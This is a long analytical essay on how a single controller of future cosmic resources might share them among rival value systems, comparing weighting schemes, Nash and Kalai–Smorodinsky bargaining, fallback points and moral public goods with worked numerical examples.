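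Tideman's definition could be used to test whether views are the same, based on how everyone else ranks them. It would need some adjustment to handle ties. Home's adherents don't care what happens to distant galaxies, so they would rank both Growth doctrines level with Shrine, and those ties would stop the doctrines from counting as clones.

Weights that fall gradually as views become more alike would avoid a sharp threshold. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use such weights to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A training algorithm turns these choices into a reward function, which scores answers. They call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes no existing answer's score by more than that tolerance, and the two similar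 answers' scores differ by no more than the same amount. The definition assumes that the data reflect people's true rates of preference. They prove that the standard algorithm, regularised maximum likelihood estimation, is not robust, but that a weighted version is if each person's valuation changes only gradually between similar answers.

An answer's weight is the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one of the 0.375 answers cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In a small experiment with descriptions of Paris, the standard algorithm favoured romance before near-copies were added and art afterwards,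 while the weighted algorithm's results barely changed.

The clones in this work are answers, and the theorem is about the stability of scores, so it doesn't show how to divide resources among value systems. A controller could still use the same weights. A group would then gain nothing by adding an exact duplicate of its doctrine, but it would gain a little by adding a slightly different version. In the square, the corner and its near-copy together hold 42 per cent, up from 37.5, because the copy extends into unoccupied space. The controller would also have to decide which features of a value system to map, how to measure distance and where the map ends, and each choice would change the shares. Isolated views would get the largest shares, so groups would have reason to describe themselves as unlike everyone else.

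Grouping clones together doesn't determine who controls the group's share. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, point out that Tideman's condition doesn't settle which clone should win. In one of their examples, nine of twelve voters prefer one clone to the other, yet the single transferable vote, which is independent of clones, elects the less popular one. Under a stricter condition they study, composition consistency, a rule must pick the best set of clones and then the best candidate within it. A controller could likewise divide resources among families of views first, then within each family. But if it used equal shares at both stages, a single dissenter among Growth's six adherents could claim half of the family's 33.3 units, so adherents would again have an incentive to split, this time within the family.

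### Weighting by number of adherents

The controller could weight each value system by the number of people who hold it. The shares are then 90, 6 and 4 units, as under equal shares per person, except that each group holds its share jointly. A group of six gains nothing by splitting into two doctrines with three adherents each, because each doctrine would receive 3 units.

A compromise that gives small groups some extra weight still rewards splitting. If weights follow the square root of the number of adherents, Growth receives 17.6 units as one doctrine and 23.2 as two. A group gains by splitting whenever its two parts together would weigh more than the whole, and two groups gain by merging whenever they would weigh more as one. Among weights that depend only on the number of adherents, only strictly proportional ones avoid both incentives. A controller therefore can't favour rare views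 without rewarding splitting unless it considers the content of the views.

One argument for counting adherents is fairness to people. Another is that a view's popularity might be evidence that it is correct. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem that seems to support this. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right, and each member independently has the same chance, greater than one half, of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

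Taken literally, the theorem supports weights far more extreme than proportional ones. Suppose one of the three views is correct, all three are equally likely beforehand, and each person has a 36 per cent chance of adopting the correct one and a 32 per cent chance of adopting each of the others. With ninety adherents for Home and six for Growth, Home would then be about 20,000 times as likely as Growth to be correct. A controller that accepted these assumptions would have no reason to treat Growth as 6 per cent likely to be right.

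The theorem's conditions don't hold for moral views, because people rarely form them independently. Forethought describes several ways agreement can spread without anyone discovering a moral truth. People who voice unusual views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. Conquerors have converted whole populations. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Even if the correlation between any two adherents' judgements is only 0.01, the average of a billion judgements is no more reliable than the average of about a hundred independent ones.

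The accuracy condition may also fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the correct view would strike most people as alien. If so, people may do worse than chance at identifying it, and each additional adherent would then be slight evidence against a view.

The controller could still treat numbers as some evidence for a view by counting how many times people reached it independently, instead of how many people hold it. A view that several traditions reached without contact has more support than one that a single empire spread. So does a view that people reached from different starting points after long reflection, though there are few examples so far. Forethought compares present-day moral agreement to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but that is little evidence of where they would be after a hundred miles.

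### Weighting by credence

If what matters is whether a view is correct, the controller could weight each value system by its credence, the probability it assigns to that system being right. The philosopher Harry Lloyd defends this approach in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He imagines a banker who plans to give her earnings to charity. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations.

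Under most approaches, she should give everything to health. My Favorite Theory implies this because she has more credence in the theory that favours health. Maximising expected value usually implies it too. Suppose that, according to each theory, its own cause is five times as good per dollar as the other. If she gives h per cent to health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100. Lloyd finds a 60–40 split more plausible. He models each theory as an economic agent who owns a share of her money equal to her credence in it, and who can spend that share or trade with the other agent.

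Trade matters when the owners of the shares would otherwise work against each other. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If half of her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the two cancel out. Both owners would rather spend all the money on malaria nets, so they agree to do that.

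The approach also limits how much a theory can gain from the stakes being enormous if it is true. A religion on which saving one soul is worth more than saving any number of lives could dominate an expected-value calculation even at a tiny credence, but under Lloyd's approach it would start with only a tiny share.

The choice of weights can matter a lot. If a controller has 90 per cent credence in Growth and 5 per cent in each of the other two value systems, equal shares give Growth a third of the resources, while shares weighted by credence give it 90 per cent.

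| Weights | Home units | Growth units | Shrine units | Units idle | Average over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 0.556 |
| By adherents | 90 | 6 | 4 | 89 | 0.367 |
| By credence | 5 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 0.650 |

This controller gave Shrine nothing when it maximised expected score. Credence weights give Shrine 5 units and lower the expected score, by the controller's own estimate, from 0.94 to 0.86. The high average in the last row depends on the controller having little credence in Home, the view that leaves resources idle. A controller certain of its own view would give that view everything, so credence weights protect other people only if the controller already has doubts. They also reward claimants for influencing the controller, as imposition does.

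Splitting Growth into two doctrines shouldn't matter here, because the controller can divide Growth's 90 per cent between them, but it may not do so in practice. Lloyd mentions evidence that savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He considers the objection that splitting money between moral theories is the same kind of mistake, and replies that his intuition about the moral case holds up much better on reflection. Even if he is right, a controller that sees Growth listed twice may, like the savers, give it more.

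Large donors already do something similar. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described its practice of "worldview diversification", or putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. Its argument rested partly on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenfold increase in funding only doubles what a worldview achieves. Splitting the money evenly then achieves 14 units of good (5 + 9 × 1), while giving it all to the best worldview achieves 10 (5 × 2).

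Open Philanthropy's other main argument applies more directly to a sole controller. In it, people with different values negotiate before they know how much each will own. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more will fund the others' most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On the same figures, whoever becomes rich loses about half of what they could have achieved, and everyone else gains far more. Like the insurance argument for equal shares per person, this one gives people with linear views, such as Growth and Shrine, little reason to agree.

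The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, works with four worldviews, according to its *Worldview Diversification*: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. They differ in evidence and strategy as well as in values. It generally funds each according to how credible it seems, and says it has no precise formula. A grant-maker can manage without one because it can move money when its views change. Lloyd, too, thinks later decisions should reflect later evidence. A controller can't make such corrections in distant galaxies, so errors in its initial credences would be permanent there.

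### A cruel view and a popular creed

Suppose a 101st person joins the three-view case and wants as much suffering as possible. With equal weights, this person's view receives 25 units, as many as the Home view, which 90 people hold. Similarity-based weights might give it even more, because it probably lies far from the other views on the map. The averages can't reflect the damage, because they are calculated as if no use of resources were worse than leaving them idle.

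Weighting by adherents reduces the cruel view's share to about 1 unit, which could still produce immense suffering if a unit is a hundredth of the reachable universe. Weighting by credence reduces the share almost to nothing if the controller is nearly sure that cruelty is wrong, but it does the same to any harmless view the controller finds absurd. Requiring at least four adherents would exclude the lone sadist and keep Shrine, but it would also exclude a gentle view with three adherents. To stop the cruelty without penalising rare views, the controller has to judge each view by what it would do with its share, and could, for example, ban cruel uses.

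A popular value system raises the opposite problem. Suppose 100 systems each receive 1 per cent of the resources, and one has a billion adherents while another has ten. Each member of the smaller group then controls 100 million times as much as each member of the larger one. If the larger group's values are satiable, its members may not mind, because 1 per cent still comes to at least 10 million stars each on Bostrom and colleagues' estimate of the reachable stars. If its values are linear, its billion members have the same complaint that Growth's adherents have under equal shares per person.

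Followers of a religion that large could also respond by registering its existing denominations separately. If it had 200, the list would grow from 100 systems to 299, and the religion's combined share would rise from 1 per cent to 67 per cent without anyone changing their beliefs.

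## Simulating a Nash bargain

Equal shares waste resources when some claimants can't use all they receive. In the three-view case, equal shares leave 89 units idle if the controller counts people and 32 if it counts value systems, although Growth and Shrine could use the surplus. A controller could instead work out the agreement the parties would reach if each had some bargaining power, and then carry it out. This would remove the need for the parties to trust each other to keep promises, which was the main obstacle to the trade between Victoria and Paul.

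### Nash's axioms and formula

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash studied two people who can both gain from an agreement but prefer different terms. He assumed that they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Few real negotiators are like this, but a controller with very capable AI could simulate an equally skilled negotiator for each party.

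Nash then set out conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet. As Kaczmarek and colleagues state them, there are four:

- Multiplying all of one party's utilities by the same positive number does not change the agreement (scale invariance).
- No other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else (Pareto optimality).
- Parties with the same utilities and the same fallback end up equally well off (symmetry).
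- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. With weights, the quantity to maximise is

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

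where uᵢ is the value of the outcome to party i, dᵢ is the value of the fallback point to that party, and wᵢ is the party's weight. Nash's own version gives everyone the same weight. A controller that uses unequal weights gives up the symmetry axiom.

The product favours outcomes in which everyone gains something. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one agreement gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The totals are equal, but the first agreement is better by this measure because 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. With equal weights, the controller should move a unit from one party to another whenever the move raises the second party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the first's.

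To use the formula, a controller has to list the parties, give each a weight, measure how much each values every feasible outcome, and set the fallback point. The fallback point can change the answer a great deal. The calculations below set it at zero, meaning everyone gets nothing without an agreement.

Measuring values is hard because the formula depends on how each party ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the formula to a person torn between moral theories. They note that some theories don't fit it, such as one that judges every gamble by its worst possible result. A controller would have to leave out people who hold such views or assign them preferences they don't have.

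Instead of using Nash's formula, the controller could simulate negotiators making offers and counter-offers, but the result would vary from run to run. *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* (Wolpert and Bono, 2013) describes how people in bargaining experiments reach many different agreements in the same situation. It adapts some of Nash's axioms to predict how likely each agreement is, and under standard conditions Nash's solution is the most likely. The formula seems the better choice for a controller that will bargain only once, because it gives one answer that anyone with the same inputs can check.

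### Why exaggeration doesn't help

If Shrine's adherents claim that each monument matters a thousand times more than they first said, every outcome's product becomes a thousand times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2019) gives the example of two risk-neutral people dividing a cake. If the cake is worth one euro to the first person, Nash's solution divides it the same way whether it is worth one euro or a thousand to the second.

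This means the controller doesn't have to compare how much an outcome matters to different people or under different moral theories. It also limits the influence of views that imply astronomical stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the formula more resistant to such views than the usual way of handling moral uncertainty, but an unlikely theory can still prevail if failure to reach a bargain would be far worse by its rivals' standards than by its own.

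People who really do care more may object that the rule ignores how much they care. Bastianello and LiCalzi describe a mediator who would take this into account. She doesn't know the least each party will accept, so she proposes the division that both are most likely to accept. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both say yes is the product of each one's chance of saying yes, which gives Nash's multiplication an everyday meaning. But she may expect someone to hold out for more when the cake is worth a thousand euros to them, and so propose a different division.

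The strength of a party's wishes doesn't affect the result, but how quickly extra resources lose value to that party does. Suppose that Shrine's adherents valued monuments in proportion to the square root of the resources used, so that four times the resources were only twice as good. If they bargained with Growth over 99 units, the formula would give them 33 units instead of 49.5. The rule therefore favors parties whose wants don't level off, and a party could gain by pretending that its own don't.

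### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Economists have disputed the independence axiom more than the others. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with monotonicity, which requires that a party never lose when the options change in its favour. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Like Nash's solution, it is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by scale, as Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*.

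Suppose Growth and Shrine are the only parties and have 100 units to divide. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each. Now suppose Shrine's adherents decide that monuments beyond the fiftieth unit add nothing. Nash's solution still gives each party 50 units, because the change only makes some divisions that it had not selected less attractive. Shrine then gets everything it wants, while Growth gets half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives Growth 66.7 units and Shrine 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of what it wants.

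Someone who thinks a fair agreement should depend on what each side could have hoped for will prefer the second result. This objection to the independence axiom goes back to a 1957 textbook on game theory, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention it. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is bad for claimants with modest wants. In the three-view case it would give Home about half a unit and the others 49.75 units each, so all three would score 0.4975. Another half a unit would satisfy Home completely and lower the scores of Growth and Shrine by only a quarter of a percentage point each. The solution would also give Home's adherents a reason to lie, since they would get 33.3 units by claiming to have linear wants.

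### The three-view case

If people are the parties, the controller maximises h⁹⁰ × g⁶ × s⁴, where h, g and s are the scores of Home, Growth and Shrine. Home's score rises only up to 1 unit of resources, and ninety parties benefit when it rises, so Home gets exactly 1 unit. The controller divides the other 99 units between Growth and Shrine, the two linear views, in the ratio of six people to four. If value systems are the parties, the controller maximises h × g × s, and Growth and Shrine get equal amounts.

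| Parties | Home units | Growth units | Shrine units | Average over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 59.4 | 39.6 | 0.663 |
| Value systems | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 0.663 |
| Value systems, with Growth listed twice | 1 | 66 | 33 | 0.663 |

Every row reaches the maximum average, and no units are unused. Growth does almost ten times as well as it did under equal shares per person, while Home's adherents still have all they want. They might object that ninety people out of a hundred get one per cent of the resources. With a fallback of zero, their numbers protect them from getting less than they need but don't entitle them to a surplus they could give away or bargain with.

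The last row shows what happens if Growth's adherents register two doctrines that differ only in name. Both doctrines value every flourishing life equally, so the controller now maximises h × g × g × s and gives Growth two-thirds of the 99 units. With k such doctrines, Growth would get k/(k + 1) of the units, or about 85 if each of its six adherents registered one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that splitting a value system in name only has no effect if the copies divide the original's weight between them. For example, g^0.3 × g^0.2 = g^0.5. Weights based on credence or on the number of adherents are divided in this way, but a weight of 1 for every listed value system is not.

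### Hybrid goods

So far, each unit has served only one view. Suppose the controller's AI finds that it can build inhabited monuments, whose residents flourish while they look after the shrines. Each unit used for these monuments is worth 0.8 of a unit to each of Growth and Shrine. The controller would then put all 99 units into them, and both views would score 0.792, up from 0.495. The average over views would rise to 0.861.

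With equal weights, a hybrid good improves on a simple division whenever a unit of it is worth more than half a unit to each side. For a controller running the calculation, the hybrid only has to be feasible, whereas two owners of separate shares would have to find each other, agree on a design and check that the other had built it.

A good hybrid also makes it harder for a doctrine to gain by splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a compromise that gives each of two theories 0.7 of what it wants. The formula selects the compromise for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7 in either theory, so changes in weight within that range have no effect. If the hybrid gives each theory 0.8 of what it wants, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. Growth would then have to split into more than four nominal doctrines, against Shrine's one, before the controller moved any resources from inhabited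 monuments to settlements without shrines.

The inhabited monuments may be too convenient an example, given how specific linear wants tend to be.

### Bargaining and expected value

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with the standard approach to moral uncertainty, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person who follows this approach scores each act by how strongly each moral theory favours it, then picks the act with the highest average score, weighted by their credence in each theory.

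The two approaches give very different results for an unlikely linear view. The controller with 90 per cent credence in Growth and 5 per cent each in Home and Shrine gave Shrine nothing when it maximised expected score. If it uses Nash's formula with its credences as weights, it gives Home 1 unit, Growth 93.8 and Shrine 5.2, and its expected score falls from 0.94 to 0.90. Dividing the resources by credence lowered the score further, to 0.86, because it left units idle under Home.

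Maximising expected choiceworthiness also requires a common scale for theories that may not share one. One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah is assessing four grant applications and is uncertain whether animals matter morally.

| Application | Value if animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
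|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories. If he equalises the gaps for the first three applications, eradicating the disease is the best choice. Adding the rat experiments, which neither theory would choose, widens the gap on the first theory from 10 points to 70. The other differences on that theory then count for a seventh as much, and cash becomes the best choice. Under Nash's formula, the disease project is best either way, provided the bad application doesn't also shift the fallback point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that equalising the gaps can avoid the problem if the gaps are measured only among serious contenders, so they consider the two approaches roughly equal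 on this point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining poorly explains why many people want to split a donation between causes. For theories that are linear in money, an even split scores no higher under the formula than a coin toss to decide which cause gets everything. Most people who want to split their donation would prefer the split to the coin toss. Likewise, if value systems are the parties, a coin toss for all 99 units is as good for Growth and Shrine as 49.5 units each. The objection has less force here, since both views are linear and their adherents are indifferent between the two. But a controller that prefers a division to a gamble needs a reason that the formula doesn't provide.

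### One bargain or many

A more serious objection is that the result can depend on how the controller groups its decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell below lists the utilitarian value first and the common-sense value second.

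| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the theories favor opposite options both times, and the formula's solution is to toss a coin twice, which has an expected value of 0 on each theory. But if she treats the two decisions as one, she can let two people die and give the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both theories. She then follows each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory. With a fallback of −10 for each theory, the product of the gains is 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin tosses.

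A controller that divides space region by region would make the same mistake. Suppose the resources lie in two regions of 50 units each. Growth can get nine-tenths of its attainable value from the nearer region, because settlers would arrive there sooner, and Shrine can get nine-tenths from the farther one, because its faith holds that region sacred. If the controller simulates a separate bargain over each region, each view gets half of both regions and scores 0.5. In a single bargain over both, Growth takes the nearer region, Shrine takes the farther one, and each scores 0.9.

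Bargaining over everything at once would solve the problem in principle, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that nobody can plan every decision they will ever face, and that any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty as long as the theories agree that the issues are separable. This is one of their two main reasons for tentatively preferring it in their 2019 draft. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude only that neither approach is clearly better.

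Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule they call decisionism to defend bargaining. They argue that a person's options are the plans that the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should treat them as one decision, but she can't decide the rest of her life now. Under this rule, a sole controller should bargain over many decisions at once, because its AI could compare very large plans. It would still face discoveries it couldn't have planned for and need new bargains, each of which could miss exchanges that an earlier one might have included.

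### Moral public goods

The largest gains from a central bargain may come from things that nearly everyone values slightly. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. They value a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and don't care about anyone else's copies. The value they place on each of these goods grows in proportion to its quantity.

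If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, a galaxy of their own copies is worth 1,000. When everyone makes copies, each person gets 1,000. When everyone produces the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it, so each person gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much.

With separate shares, however, nobody has a reason to contribute. Someone who switches from copies to the shared good gives up 1,000 and gains 1, whatever the others do. Even if the other 999,999 people all contribute, the last person does better by making copies and still enjoying what the rest have built. Everyone can reason this way, so the shared good gets no resources.

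People could try to solve this with a contract that binds them only if enough others sign. Forethought finds that such contracts are surprisingly fragile. If everyone must sign, a single refusal stops the contract from taking effect. If 90 per cent is enough, each person hopes to be among the 10 per cent who don't pay.

Forethought models a group of 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on their own copies. Once 900 have signed a contract to fund the good, each signer pays a dollar and receives nine dollars' worth of value. In equilibrium, each person has about an 89.5 per cent chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, the contract would return $900 of value for each dollar paid if it succeeded, but it would succeed only 0.001 per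 cent of the time.

A controller that computes a Nash bargain avoids this problem because nobody decides whether to contribute. It compares whole outcomes and puts every galaxy into the shared good, which gives all million parties 1,000 times as much. Forethought considers taxation the best available way to pay for such goods, but acknowledges that taxes make people fund things they don't value. Nash's formula treats dissenters better. If one of the million cared only about copies, that person would get one galaxy to fill with them, and the other 999,999 would go to the shared good. Someone who secretly valued the shared good could therefore gain about 0.1 per cent by posing as a dissenter, but if everyone did so, the whole gain from the shared good would disappear.

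The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the parties are value systems, with each person's wish for copies as a separate system and the shared good as one more. With equal weights for these million and one systems, the shared good gets about one galaxy. To capture the gain, the controller has to treat each person's selfish and moral wishes as belonging to a single party.

### When the gain shrinks or disappears

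The gain in the example depends on people having linear wants and on enough people taking part. Fewer than 1,000 people would do better to make copies, because each would gain less from the shared good than they gave up for it. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and finds ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible. At the highest ratios, even a bargain among everyone now alive might not direct resources to the shared good.

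Some people may devote a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes, however much good those resources would do. Forethought notes that people today rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that charities are far more effective than they had thought. For people like this, coordination means that their spending produces more of the shared good, but it doesn't lead them to spend more. The same pattern can arise from a Nash bargain between two parts of one person, one that cares only about private projects and one that cares only about moral ones. In Forethought's version, the moral part values only the person's own spending, not what anyone else might contribute.

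If people's private wants stop abruptly, a bargain can give less to a shared good than a dictator would. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person values the first unit of private goods at 1, further private goods at nothing, and each unit of the shared good at 0.001. A dictator spends 1 unit on himself and 999 on the shared good. But if 500 people bargain, a unit of the shared good is worth 0.5 to them combined, less than the 1 each person gets from a first private unit. Each person therefore gets a private unit first, and the remaining 500 units go to the shared good. The bargain still gives the 500 people what they want, but a controller that cared mainly about the shared good would have no reason to share power with them.

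When wants level off gradually, coordination matters even more. Suppose that 100 people value private and shared goods in proportion to the square root of the resources used, and give the shared good a tenth of the weight of their private goods. Forethought's equations imply that a dictator with these preferences would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the shared good. The 100 people would spend 50 per cent if they coordinated, but only 0.01 per cent if each acted alone, which is less than the dictator would spend.

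The parties also need to want something in common, and it may not be what the controller hopes for. In one of Forethought's examples, people value a benefit to their own nation at a hundredth of a private good, and a benefit to everyone at a hundredth of that. If the world had ten equal nations, a bargain among all their citizens would divide the resources into ten national projects. Each citizen would get ten times as much value from a tenth of the resources spent on their own nation as from all of them spent on the universal good. People might also agree on something worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as a cause they could share, and a Nash bargain would direct resources to it if every party wanted it.

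## Choosing the fallback point of a simulated bargain

With a fallback of nothing for anyone, Nash's formula gives Growth and Shrine 49.5 units each once Home has its 1 unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons why other fallbacks can produce very different divisions: an agreement has to leave every party at least as well off as the fallback would, and a party that gains little from agreeing is in a stronger bargaining position.

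The effect is easy to calculate for two linear views with equal weight. Each side receives what it would have had without an agreement, and the formula splits the rest of the 99 units equally. If the fallback gives Growth g units and Shrine s units, Growth ends up with

49.5 + (g − s)/2

and Shrine gets the remainder. Suppose that in a world of many powers Growth would have secured 10 units and Shrine 40, while conflict and mistrust would have wasted the other 49. The bargain saves those 49 units and gives each side 24.5 of them, so Growth gets 34.5 and Shrine 64.5. Only the gap between the two fallbacks matters, and each unit of it moves half a unit from one side to the other. Weighting the parties by their adherents would split the 49 units 60–40 in Growth's favour, but Shrine would still come out ahead, with 59.6 units to Growth's 39.4.

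A bad fallback harms Home much less. Even if Home would get nothing under the fallback, the formula still gives it its 1 unit, because a unit matters far more to Home than to the others. Hybrid goods also make the fallback less important. If the controller can build the inhabited monuments that serve both Growth and Shrine, the formula puts all 99 units into them, whether the fallbacks are both zero or are 10 and 40. The fallback therefore matters most for linear views that have no way to benefit each other.

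### What the controller would really do

When a firm and a union negotiate, the fallback is what would actually happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious equivalent when moral theories "bargain" in one person's mind, so they look for whichever fallback makes the bargaining theory work best. A sole controller does have an actual fallback, but it is an awkward one, because without an agreement the controller would do whatever it liked.

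If the controller would have imposed the Growth view without a bargain, Growth's fallback is all 100 units. Any agreement that gives something to the others leaves Growth worse off, so Growth keeps everything. If the controller would have imposed the Home view, 99 units would have gone unused, and the bargain gives Growth and Shrine 49.5 each. The result therefore depends on the controller's own values, and a controller that wants to share is trying to limit their influence. A controller that would share anyway can't use this fallback, because what it would do without a bargain is what it has to decide, so it has to use an imaginary one.

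### Imaginary fallbacks

The simplest fallback is that nobody gets anything, and claimants can't influence it. It also keeps people with modest wants easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, consider people who mainly want ordinary comforts but also have a weaker, linear wish for more of something else. In a Nash bargain held today, such people might get most of what they want from the comforts alone. Once they are rich, they already have the comforts, so only the linear wish remains and they compete with everyone else for galaxies. A fallback in which everyone is already rich would have the same effect.

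The fallback could also be equal shares per person. The bargain then can't leave anyone worse off than equal shares would, and it puts the idle units to use. But Home's adherents start with 90 units and already have all they want. Their gain is zero under every agreement, so the product of the gains is always zero and the formula can't rank the agreements. The controller can get round this by guaranteeing Home its score of 1 and letting the other two bargain from 6 and 4 units, which gives Growth 50.5 and Shrine 48.5. Equal shares can still be gamed in the same ways when they serve as the fallback, though. If Shrine's adherents first make 96 copies of themselves, the fallbacks become 3.1 and 51, and Shrine gets 73.5 units.

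The fallback could also be a random dictator lottery, in which one claimant, picked by chance, decides everything. Each party's fallback score is its expected score from the lottery. Linear views are risk-neutral, so the lottery is worth the same to them as equal shares.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest an "anti-utopia point", at which every party gets the worst available outcome by its own standards. Terrible options can then affect the result even if nobody would choose them. Among Abdullah's four grant applications, for example, the rat experiments would set one theory's fallback at −50. Nash's formula would then select cash for poor communities, with a product of 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. If the fallback is instead the worst of the three serious applications, the disease project wins by 45 to 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the influence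 of terrible options as a reason to count only efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcomes. In the three-view case, each view's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, so this fallback is the same as the first.

The remaining candidates depend on power. One is the balance that a world of many powers would have reached, as in the example with 10 and 40 units. The other is the worst that each party could inflict on its rivals.

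The three-view case has excluded threats so far. Suppose that Growth's adherents think a miserable life is worse than no life, and that Shrine can threaten to create such lives if talks fail. If carrying out the threat would be as bad for Growth as losing 50 units, and would make Shrine no worse off, the fallbacks are −50 for Growth and 0 for Shrine. Agreement is then worth 149 units to the two sides together, made up of the 99 they divide and the 50 that Growth avoids losing. Each side gains 74.5 over its fallback, which leaves Growth with 24.5 units and Shrine with 74.5.

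| Fallback | Growth's fallback | Shrine's fallback | Growth gets | Shrine gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for anyone | 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Equal shares or a lottery, by value system | 33.3 | 33.3 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Equal shares or a lottery, by person | 6 | 4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Imagined balance of power | 10 | 40 | 34.5 | 64.5 |
| Costless threat by Shrine | −50 | 0 | 24.5 | 74.5 |

Home gets 1 unit in every row and no resources go unused, so all five divisions reach the maximum average of 0.663. The controller therefore can't use the average to choose between them.

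### Bargaining with threats

Nash extended his theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the procedure in two stages. First, each player declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations determine the fallback. The players then coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that fallback. Since both know how the second stage works, each picks the threat that will improve its final share, even if carrying it out would be pointless.

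When the players can pay each other, the first player gets s/2 + d/2 and the second gets s/2 − d/2. Here s is the largest total the two can earn together, and d is the value of a contest in which the first player tries to maximize its payoff minus the second's, while the second tries to minimize that difference. In Shrine's case s is 99 and d is 50, which again gives 74.5 and 24.5.

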